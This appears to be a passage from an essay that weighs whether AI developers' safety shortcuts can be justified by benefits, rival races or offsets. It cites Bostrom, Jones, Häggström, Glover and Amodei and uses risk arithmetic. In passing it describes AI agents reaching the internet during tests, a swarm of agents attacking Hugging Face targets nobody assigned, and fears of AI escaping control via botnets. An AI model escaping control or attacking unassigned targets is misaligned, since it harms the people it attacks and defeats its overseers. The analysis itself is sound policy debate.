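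Bostrom's figures also give a generous upper limit on the benefit of gaining four weeks. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 4.8 million people die in that time. A shortcut could save that many lives if it brought superintelligence four weeks closer, superintelligence prevented every one of those deaths from its first day, and no one else would have built it. With 8 billion lives at stake, the break-even risk would then be about 1 in 1,700. Above that, the shortcut would be expected to kill more people than it saves, even under these assumptions. No lapse at a developer so far has come close to meeting these conditions. Bostrom doubts that even AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments have to get through clinical trials and then reach people around the world.

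#### Whether future people count

The case for hurrying depends on counting only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, instead counted everyone who might ever live. On that view, each year of delay in spreading through space means that vast numbers of happy lives go unlived. But extinction would lose all of them, and galaxies last for billions of years, so he concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

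By that standard four weeks are worth almost nothing, as the break-even risks show:

| What four weeks gain | What is at stake | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 770 lives, from the invented drug | 10,000 lives | about 8% |
| 770 lives, from the invented drug | 8 billion lives | about 1 in 10 million |
| 4.8 million lives, from the daily deaths that Bostrom cites in 2026 | 8 billion lives | about 1 in 1,700 |
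| Four weeks of a civilization spread across the galaxies, as Bostrom imagined it in 2003 | The whole of that future | below 1 in 13 billion |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 7 million, and nearly all of that difference comes from the choice of whose welfare counts. Critics of the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* focused on this choice. In the discussion beneath the paper, one of them argued that it settles the answer in advance, because anyone who assumes that only present people's welfare matters, and that only AI can make them live for centuries, will gamble on AI. The same critic asked what politicians would say if everyone alive became infertile but lived happily. Practically all of them would call it a catastrophe, though there is little wrong with it if only existing people's welfare counts.

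Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever be born. They spend far more on amenities for the living than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave large debts to their successors. In another reply about *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

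The mathematician Olle Häggström objected in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He also complained that the paper never mentions consent. His guess about how people would react is plausible, though it isn't a survey, and it points to a real gap. The models count how long and how well people would live, but leave out most of what else people want, including that humanity should continue after them.

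### Growth and the value of getting richer

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth. In one version of his model, AI makes people about 50 times richer over 40 years but has a 1% chance of ending the world in each of those years, for a total risk of about one in three. People with log utility would accept that risk for that gain, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

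Log utility means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Going from $1 million a year to $2 million is as good as going from $10,000 to $20,000, which many people find hard to believe. The usual alternative uses a coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money matters less as a person gets richer. Log utility corresponds to a coefficient of 1. Jones finds that at 2 or more, the acceptable risk in the models is very low. In a version with a one-time risk, it drops from about 33% to 2% or less.

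This is because well-being then has a ceiling. At a coefficient of 2, becoming 50 times richer provides 98% of the well-being that any amount of money could add. Since the possible gain is limited, so is the risk worth accepting for it. Jones finds that this holds even for a "singularity" in which growth explodes.

According to Bostrom's summary of Jones's work, people should tolerate a much greater risk from AI if it would lower death rates as well as raise incomes. This makes sense because the lives put at risk are then weighed against lives that could be saved. Ending cancer is a much better reason to risk extinction than giving people more consumer goods when they already have plenty. A developer whose models mostly help people write emails and software therefore has a weaker case for taking extinction-level risks than its revenue might suggest.

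Both sets of models are about AI as a whole. Growing 50 times richer in 40 years takes growth of about 10% a year, so a four-week delay at the start would leave people less than 1% poorer at any later date than without it. Jones's willing gamblers accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 50 times richer, but nobody should expect them to accept a risk anywhere near that large for a gain of less than 1%.

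Others have found moderate risks acceptable without assuming extreme benefits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, a result that surprised its author. The model also implies that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept higher risks than that. If so, a developer's willingness to take a risk that could also kill its own staff is weak evidence that the risk is worth taking for everyone else.

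### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) compares Altman's decision whether to release GPT-5 to a taxi driver's offer to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's close relatives. Häggström argues that any sane passenger would refuse, but acknowledges that the cases differ. GPT-5 might do vastly more good than saving five minutes. However, releasing it puts 8 billion people at risk instead of four, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and Altman, unlike the taxi driver, doesn't ask the people at risk whether they agree.

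The taxi analogy is unfair to developers when applied to AI as a whole, because the passengers lose almost nothing by waiting. Surgery is a better analogy for that case, since a patient who refuses the operation dies of the disease. But the taxi is a better analogy for a shortcut, because the passengers will get to the other side either way and would only arrive five minutes sooner. In the surgery analogy, a shortcut is more like skipping the scan so that the operation can take place this week instead of next month. A patient with days to live might agree to that, but most patients would want the scan.

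In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed that everyone has a "Faust parameter," the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to all its greatest questions. He put his own as high as 2%. His examples of what a clever enough model might supply included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

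This is a rare case of someone explicitly accepting a chance of catastrophe for the sake of knowledge. But he accepts the 2% risk in exchange for all the answers. Even if everyone shared his curiosity, a developer that speeds up one answer by a month would be entitled to only a tiny fraction of that risk.

Häggström describes the parameter a little differently, as the risk of extinction below which a person would not stop AI development, and says that Aaronson defends it partly by the hope that AI will save people from other dangers. Aaronson expresses that hope more clearly in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), where he also separates the risk he would accept from his estimate of the actual risk. He gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part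 in saving humanity. On balance he favored going ahead, though "with extreme caution," which leaves no obvious room for dropping precautions.

Activists in the 1970s and 1980s fought nuclear power because they sincerely believed they were protecting the world. Aaronson thinks they drove up its cost, kept countries dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause climate change. Precautions can do great harm that nobody thinks to blame on them, which is why the formula counts expected benefit as well as added risk. But the activists held back an entire technology for decades, and a four-week test would have to be repeated a great many times to do comparable damage.

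The risk also recurs with each release. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and the rest. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive, because the chance of surviving them all is 0.98^35, or about 49%. To keep the total risk at 2% over the same 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

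The sum is right only if every release adds the same risk. Surviving 20 releases might be evidence that such models are safer than people feared, which would make the later risks smaller. But each new model is more capable than the last, which could make them larger. Either way, a developer has to judge a shortcut as one of many that it and other developers may take.

### Very small probabilities

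A release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone kills 8,000 people on average. Häggström thinks that figure deserves very serious weight, but he won't call such a release wrong on that basis alone, because he is hesitant about multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss. People have distrusted this kind of reasoning since the 17th century, when Blaise Pascal used a similar method to argue that even a slight chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

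Expected-value calculations that count possible future people give strange advice if applied consistently. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but counting the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future raises that to 10 billion. Häggström reckons that whenever he crosses a street, the chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe is greater than 1 in 10³⁰. With the largest estimates of how many people could ever exist, even that chance gives trillions of expected deaths, which implies that nobody should cross the street.

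One possible solution is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. A developer could then ignore a shortcut's added risk of 1 in 5 million. But if each shortcut is judged separately, the developer could take any number of them, and a thousand would add a total risk of about 1 in 5,000. Anyone who rejects thresholds has to accept the strange advice about streets. Decision theorists still disagree about this, and companies have to decide about shortcuts before the debate is settled.

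Developers could better object that nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from 1 in 10,000 for an event that has never happened. This is true, but it does not favor the shortcut, since a developer that can't tell the two apart also can't show that its risk is below the break-even level. Häggström wants developers to demonstrate before release that the risk is small. Taken literally, that might stop almost any release, because no one can prove that a catastrophe won't happen. A more workable test is whether skipping the precaution could plausibly lead to the catastrophe. It is hard to see how it could if a company has finished its tests and only publishes the report three weeks late. Failing to check whether hacking agents can reach the internet is different, because an AI system that escapes human control would very probably need to get online.

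The worry about tiny probabilities also matters less if the overall danger isn't tiny. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. If he is right and a shortcut increases that danger by just one part in 10,000, it adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, or 80,000 expected deaths, compared with the 770 lives saved in the example. Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks that an AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. That is more a hope than an argument, but people who work on AI also disagree widely about the risk. If extinction is as unlikely as he believes, the decision depends on the risk of smaller disasters, and he worries about people using AI to hurt and kill one another.

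Hardly any of this matters for the monitors that OpenAI left off its hacking test in July. No one has named a drug or proof that running them would have delayed, so leaving them off saved few if any lives. The chance of an escape was also not tiny, since agents had already reached the internet in May.

Cutting release tests from months to days is harder to judge, because it would bring the release forward by months and some of the benefits may be real. With the same hypothetical drug, a release six months earlier would save about 5,000 lives. Much depends on which tests the developer drops. If it drops a check for rude answers, it can fairly cite the people who would benefit from an earlier release. If it drops a check on whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the shortcut is justified only if the added risk is very small, and the developer has given up its main way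 of finding out whether it is.

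## The argument that someone less careful would do it anyway

A developer that can't show that a shortcut's benefits outweigh its risks may argue that the world would have faced those risks anyway, because a rival was about to take them. This argument has four premises: rivals will build the capability whether or not this company does; the total danger is lower if a careful company leads; this company is more careful than its rivals; and it can stay ahead only by moving fast, which sometimes means skipping a precaution. The conclusion is that some shortcuts are justified.

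People use this argument to make three different claims. The replacement claim is that the company adds no risk overall, because a rival would soon have imposed the same risk. The influence claim is that a leading company raises standards across the industry by example, so it has to keep its lead. The national rivalry claim is that China will get ahead if American companies slow down. The first two claims are hard to combine, because a company whose conduct makes no difference can't also raise the industry's standards by example.

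### Replacement

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that this argument would excuse almost anything, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. He also thinks the argument is very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

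Glover thinks some familiar replies fail. One is to ask the scientist what would happen if everyone did the same. But a full description of his choice includes the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused, and if everyone in exactly that position took the job, the result would be no worse. Another reply is to hold, with the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover admires people who live by this principle but worries that they keep their own hands clean in ways that leave other people worse off.

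Glover finds a reply based on side effects more promising. The scientist could spend the same years on something useful. By taking the job, he makes weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who think well of him, and he will look like a hypocrite if he later campaigns against it. Glover pays special attention to spirals, in which each person who does something makes the next person more likely to do it, as in a run on a currency. He accepts that the argument that someone else would do it anyway succeeds if the side effects are too small, as they might be for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers.

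Glover remarks that it could matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell broke ranks, whereas most people attract no such attention. Frontier developers do attract attention. There are only a few of them, and they watch one another closely, as Barak's complaint about Grok 4 showed. If one takes a shortcut, another can easily use that to justify doing the same.

A company may instead admit that it adds some risk but say the amount is too small to matter. Glover answers this with a story about 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer can't dismiss its contribution to a shared danger because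 that contribution would be undetectable on its own.

### Applying the same discount to the achievement

The replacement claim also has a problem of arithmetic. The formula in the previous section multiplied the benefit of a shortcut by its counterfactual share, the part that nobody else would have supplied. A company that says its rivals would have imposed the risk anyway is asking to multiply the cost by a counterfactual share too:

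Cost = counterfactual share of the risk × added probability of harm × size of harm

If a rival is about to release a comparable model without testing it, the rival will also make that model's capabilities available. The share of the risk that would arise anyway is therefore usually similar to the share of the benefit that would arise anyway.

In the invented drug example, getting the drug to patients sooner would save about 3,850 lives, before allowing for rivals. Suppose the shortcut adds a 10% chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people, and there is an 80% chance that a rival would have produced both the drug and the danger in the same few weeks.

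| What the company discounts | Lives saved | Expected deaths | Does the shortcut look worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,850 | 10,000 | No |
| The achievement and the risk | 770 | 2,000 | No |
| Only the risk | 3,850 | 2,000 | Yes |

Discounting the risk and the benefit by the same proportion makes the decision matter less but can't change which is larger. The shortcut looks worthwhile only if the company blames the risk on the state of the industry while taking full credit for the drug.

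The share of the benefit that would have come about anyway can differ from the share of the danger. If the rival would have run the full test, the shortcut added danger to a drug that was coming anyway, which makes the shortcut look worse. The difference helps the company's case only if the rival would have created the danger without the benefit. One example might be a government that wanted the model for its army and kept it from hospitals.

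AI companies also differ from Glover's scientist, who fills a job that nobody else can then take. A developer that hurries out a model doesn't stop its rivals from releasing theirs, so "someone else would do it anyway" often means that someone else will do it as well. Two companies that each run a 1% risk of an escape create a combined risk of almost 2%. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each got into outside companies' systems, and attacks by one developer's agents didn't prevent attacks by another's.

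Developers' achievements overlap much more than the dangers they create. A theorem needs to be proved only once. Two groups announced results on fluid equations within 12 hours of each other, so neither can claim to have saved mathematics many years. Competition can therefore greatly reduce a developer's share of the credit while leaving it responsible for nearly all of the danger it creates.

Different developers' models pose some of the same dangers. If anyone can already use a rival's public model to plan an attack, a second model that gives the same help may add little risk. The claim that someone less careful would do it anyway is most plausible for this kind of misuse and least plausible for agents that escape from a company's own tests.

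### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's strategy mainly on the grounds that it influences other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he recalls that people used to talk about AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this was wrong because the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology. He reasoned that a careful company could lower the risk from other companies' models as well as its own, because they could adopt the safety techniques it published and would have to match its practices to attract the best staff.

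Amodei calls this the "race to the top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. It works partly through recruitment. When candidates tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

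Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. A leading company can do more to pull others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but well enough, and that it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front.

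There is some evidence for the influence he describes. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI was copying a precaution, but rivals may copy a leader's omissions too, so a company that takes shortcuts to stay in front could undermine the good influence that made its lead valuable. It may also gain less than it expects, because if Anthropic could do much the same good from second place, staying in first would add little.

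Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety, made this point about second place in a December 2 reply on his Substack, thezvi. He thinks Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its competitors into both races. He considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he sees the combination as a poor deal. Someone who trusted Anthropic's safeguards more could reject that judgment and still accept his point about second place.

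Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but suspects it may be misleading. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for, and the companies they reject may then overestimate how much that practice matters to applicants. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. His most serious objection is that Amodei promises to stop if AI can't be built safely but never explains why he believes it can, or how he would find out he was wrong. An argument for letting the careful company lead depends heavily on that company being able to tell when it is no longer careful enough.

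Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This interest is a reason to want evidence that Anthropic is the careful developer, though it doesn't refute the argument. Evidence is especially important because the developers all describe themselves as careful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes public commitments to responsible development from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

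OpenAI's charter contains a more demanding version of the same idea. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. If a company really cares only that a careful developer gets there first, it should be willing to let another careful developer do so.

### Why Amodei came to favor slowing down

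In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for concluding that careful building was no longer enough. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had worked together against targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to behave as if the incident had been its own.

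The 2023 calls for a pause made little sense to him because he couldn't see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone well or act coherently in the world. He writes that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

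This change of mind weakens the case for shortcuts. If current models have made safety research far more productive, a month spent studying one of them is worth more than a month of such work was in 2023, so a company loses more by skipping it. Bostrom's models supported the same conclusion.

Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress and then seek some agreement with authoritarian governments. The November essay also outlines legislation that includes speed limits on self-improving AI. He still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states might develop the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

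#### Whether rivals would really carry on

The reaction to the September essay tested the premise that rivals will continue regardless of what one company does. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal within 48 hours. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. Endorsements are easy to give, and Elon Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. But OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August while Anthropic carried on, so companies sometimes slow down without waiting for their rivals.

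Felstead describes the race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each thinks it will gain by defecting. The usual remedy is an agreement, such as a promise to pause together when a model crosses a danger threshold. American antitrust law may discourage such agreements, since competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel, and Amodei has asked for a waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that pacing rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers.

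That is a real drawback, and it makes some agreements better than others. But it doesn't excuse a company that takes a shortcut because its rivals would, if it never asked them to agree not to. Such a company treats its rivals' behavior as fixed when it might have been able to change it.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition can lead teams to take fewer precautions, even when all of them want to avoid a disaster. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

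Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it might have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at

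s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because ability then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, meaning the range of ability is twice the advantage a team can gain by dropping every precaution. The percentages follow from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

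| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' abilities increases the danger. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team knows every other team's ability, the strongest always wins, but it drops its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the danger too, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

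All this information is about capability. Companies might find it easier to stop taking safety shortcuts if they could also see how carefully their rivals were testing, although the model doesn't cover that case.

The model explains why developers take shortcuts without showing that they should. Each team does what is best by its own values, and with an enmity of 0 every team chooses complete safety, so all the danger comes from teams minding who wins. A developer that cites the race to justify shortcuts therefore has to say why a rival's success would be so bad. The people it endangers have no reason to accept lost market share as an answer, but they might accept that the rival would use AI to oppress people.

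The model also supports part of the case for a careful leader. When all capabilities are known, a team with a big enough lead takes every precaution, because it can do so and still win. But this is a reason to use a lead for safety, and it would be odd to give up that same safety to build the lead.

#### A careful leader's sum

Every team in the model has the same values, so the model can't show what happens when one company really is more careful than another. A rough calculation can illustrate that case. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2% if the careful company builds a powerful AI first and 10% if its rival does. If the careful company has a 60% chance of being first, the total risk is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%, or 5.2%.

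Now the careful company considers a shortcut that would raise its own risk from 2% to 3% and its chance of winning from 60% to 65%. The total risk would rise from 5.2% to 0.65 × 3% + 0.35 × 10%, or 5.45%, even though the company would still be much safer than its rival and more likely to win than before. To keep the total risk from rising, the shortcut would have to raise the company's chance of winning by nearly 9 percentage points.

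A company that takes a safety shortcut imposes the extra danger every time it wins, including when it would have won anyway, but the shortcut does some good only when it changes the winner. That happens less often the more secure the company's lead is. A shortcut that adds almost no risk could still do more good than harm in a close race, and so could a riskier one if the rival were extremely reckless. This is much less likely if the company is comfortably ahead or its rival is only slightly less careful.

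### National rivalry

Developers have the strongest case for fearing a rival's victory when the rival is an authoritarian state. Amodei writes that democracies must not let such states build AI first. The New Indian Express quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter."

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it is unclear why anyone should assume the United States would still control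 it.

Even if a Chinese victory would be terrible, that can justify a shortcut only if the shortcut makes it less likely. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese models trail the American frontier by about six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if Chinese companies couldn't follow closely behind American ones. They follow partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work.

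These figures are rough. The estimate of what distillation contributes rests on limited evidence, and American companies have recently made distillation harder. But if the figures are roughly right, it is misleading to say that China will reach the same capability at the same time whatever American companies do. China's speed depends partly on the leader's, as Amodei's remark about accelerating the field suggests. An American company that rushes out a model also gives Chinese developers something new to learn from.

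ChinaTalk argues that slowing development by limiting computing power or the use of AI in research would shrink the United States' lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. It says that holding finished models back for longer tests would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it, since Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to copy. The shortened tests described earlier were also pre-release tests, so competition with China is a poor reason for cutting them short.

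The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI risks, in which a leader and a follower each decide whether to race or pause. Depending on the size of the prize, the gap between them and the harm from losing control, both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will race anyway. In a fourth outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

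The newspaper thinks Amodei expects Subversion and wants to prevent it with export controls on chips. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, so sharing evidence about accidents may do more than withholding chips. Xi Jinping initially called the proposal a "Cold War playbook," according to Alberto, though by November Amodei was applauding the White House for setting up an incident hotline with Beijing.

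This rivalry is also between countries, but most of the pressure on an American developer comes from other American developers. If OpenAI releases a model two weeks before Anthropic does, the United States is no further ahead of China than if Anthropic had released first.

### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

OpenAI has written a limited form of the replacement claim into its rules. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced a revision of its safety framework in April 2025, says OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed." It would also have to announce the change, conclude that severe harm had not become noticeably more likely overall, and keep its own safeguards stricter, presumably than the rival's.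 In 2026 OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

These conditions are stricter than the argument companies usually make. The requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully rise makes sense for misuse, where a rival's unguarded model may already give attackers most of what they want. Weaker containment for OpenAI's own agents would rarely meet that requirement, because a badly guarded model elsewhere doesn't make an escape from OpenAI less harmful. The promise to announce the change gives the rival, regulators and the public a chance to object.

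The clause's weakness is that OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions hold. If several developers adopted such a clause, one reckless release could also lead each of them to relax its safeguards a little. Each might sincerely report that its own change made no meaningful difference, as each of Glover's bandits could have said about the beans he stole. A limit on the combined increase in risk would prevent this, but one company can't enforce it alone.

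Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause pledge in February 2026 went further than OpenAI's clause, because it relied on a prediction of what rivals would do during a pause. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, so a company following it could not skip a test just because it expected a competitor to be careless.

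## Whether benefits to some can make up for risks to others

A developer that can't blame its rivals for a safety shortcut may point instead to the good it does elsewhere. It may hope that helping scientists find drugs, or publishing safety techniques that anyone can use, cancels the danger it added by skipping a test. Many air passengers reason the same way when they pay a company to remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as their flight put in. Philosophers have argued about carbon offsets in some detail, and much of what they say applies to developers.

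### How a carbon offset is supposed to work

John Broome, a moral philosopher at Oxford, defended offsetting in his book *Climate Matters* and in a lecture of the same year. *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (Broome 2012) distinguishes a duty of goodness, to make the world better, from duties of justice, which people owe to particular others. A surgeon who kills a hospital visitor and gives the visitor's organs to five dying patients saves more lives than she takes, but she acts wrongly. So there must be a moral constraint against harming people, which Broome counts as a duty of justice.

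Broome then asks which of these duties requires people to cut their emissions. On a rough calculation, the average person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a lifetime, and each year's emissions shorten other people's lives by a day or two in total. Offsetting a year's emissions costs a few hundred dollars. For the same money, a charity could cure someone of tuberculosis and give them years or decades more life. Anyone who only wanted to do good should therefore keep emitting and give the money to the charity instead. Broome thinks that would be unjust to the people the emissions harm, since curing someone else does nothing for them.

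A developer that responds to a complaint about a skipped safety test by citing its drug discoveries is in effect pointing to benefits for other people. Those discoveries may do far more good than the test would have done, but the developer still hasn't justified the risk to the people it put in danger.

According to Broome, offsetting escapes this objection because it isn't a form of compensation. A person who adds a tonne of carbon dioxide and removes a tonne leaves the atmosphere as it would have been, so there is no harm to compensate for. Offsetting is also easier to get right, because an emitter can at least estimate the tonnes, while nobody knows how much harm a tonne will do or how much compensation the emitter would owe for it. A developer that skips a safety test has no comparable unit to measure, and without the test result it doesn't know how dangerous the model is or how much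 danger it would have to remove.

Broome admits that he can't say exactly where unjust harm begins, but seven features together convince him that rich people's emissions are unjust. Emitters cause harm by acting, rather than by failing to help. The harm is serious, they know about it, and they don't compensate the victims. They emit mostly for their own benefit, the victims do them little harm in return, and the emitters could easily stop.

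OpenAI's unmonitored hacking test in July 2026 shares several of these features. OpenAI ran the agents itself, could have afforded to monitor them, and faced no comparable danger from Hugging Face. But it didn't know that an attack would follow, even if it had reason to worry. A worldwide catastrophe would also endanger a developer's own staff and their families, which makes the risk more mutual than that of climate change.

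### Helping the wrong people

In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson objects that the people an offset protects are usually not the people the emissions harm. Weather is so unstable that a Sunday drive in one place and new trees in another set off separate chains of events, and the trees don't undo the effects of the drive. Decades later, some people will suffer a flood they would otherwise have escaped, while others will be spared one. If the driver has a duty to each person not to harm them, protecting one person doesn't make up for harming another.

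In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson sort offsets by what they do for the victim. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he prevents the harm. If it breaks a bone and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her but has still wronged her. He could also give to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which spares other people similar injuries, or to UNICEF, which helps other people in other ways.

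They put ordinary carbon offsets in the same class as the gift for bricklayers. That class also includes the gift of an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety abroad that saves at least as many people. Hardly anyone would say that the gift makes the arson permissible.

In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity reply that complaints about recklessness concern risk, judged on the evidence a person should have had, and not who is actually harmed. Suppose a draw from a bag will decide which of 100 people is harmed, and someone shakes the bag first. Shaking it will very probably change who is harmed, but it makes no one more likely to be harmed.

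Their main example is a river where motorboats release a toxin that endangers people downstream. Meg takes her boat out and runs an extractor that removes as much toxin from the same river as she adds. Nobody downstream is in more danger than if she had stayed at home. Greg makes the same trip but runs his extractor in a different river. This makes one town safer but puts another in more danger, and it is unclear how he could justify that to the people in the second town.

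Barry and Cullity think that someone who pays early enough to have carbon removed from the air is like Meg, while Stefánsson thinks such a person is like Greg. Elson (2024) takes a third position in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, which is that offsets probably do move climate harms from some people to others, but this need not be unjust.

John and colleagues give another example against judging by risk alone. A mercenary named Carolina fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. Then she regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She can't predict who will pick it up, so she has lowered each person's risk of death by as much as she had raised it. She still seems to have acted very wrongly. But much of the example's force comes from Carolina's intention to kill, which neither air passengers nor AI developers share. Without that intention,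 her case looks much more like Meg's.

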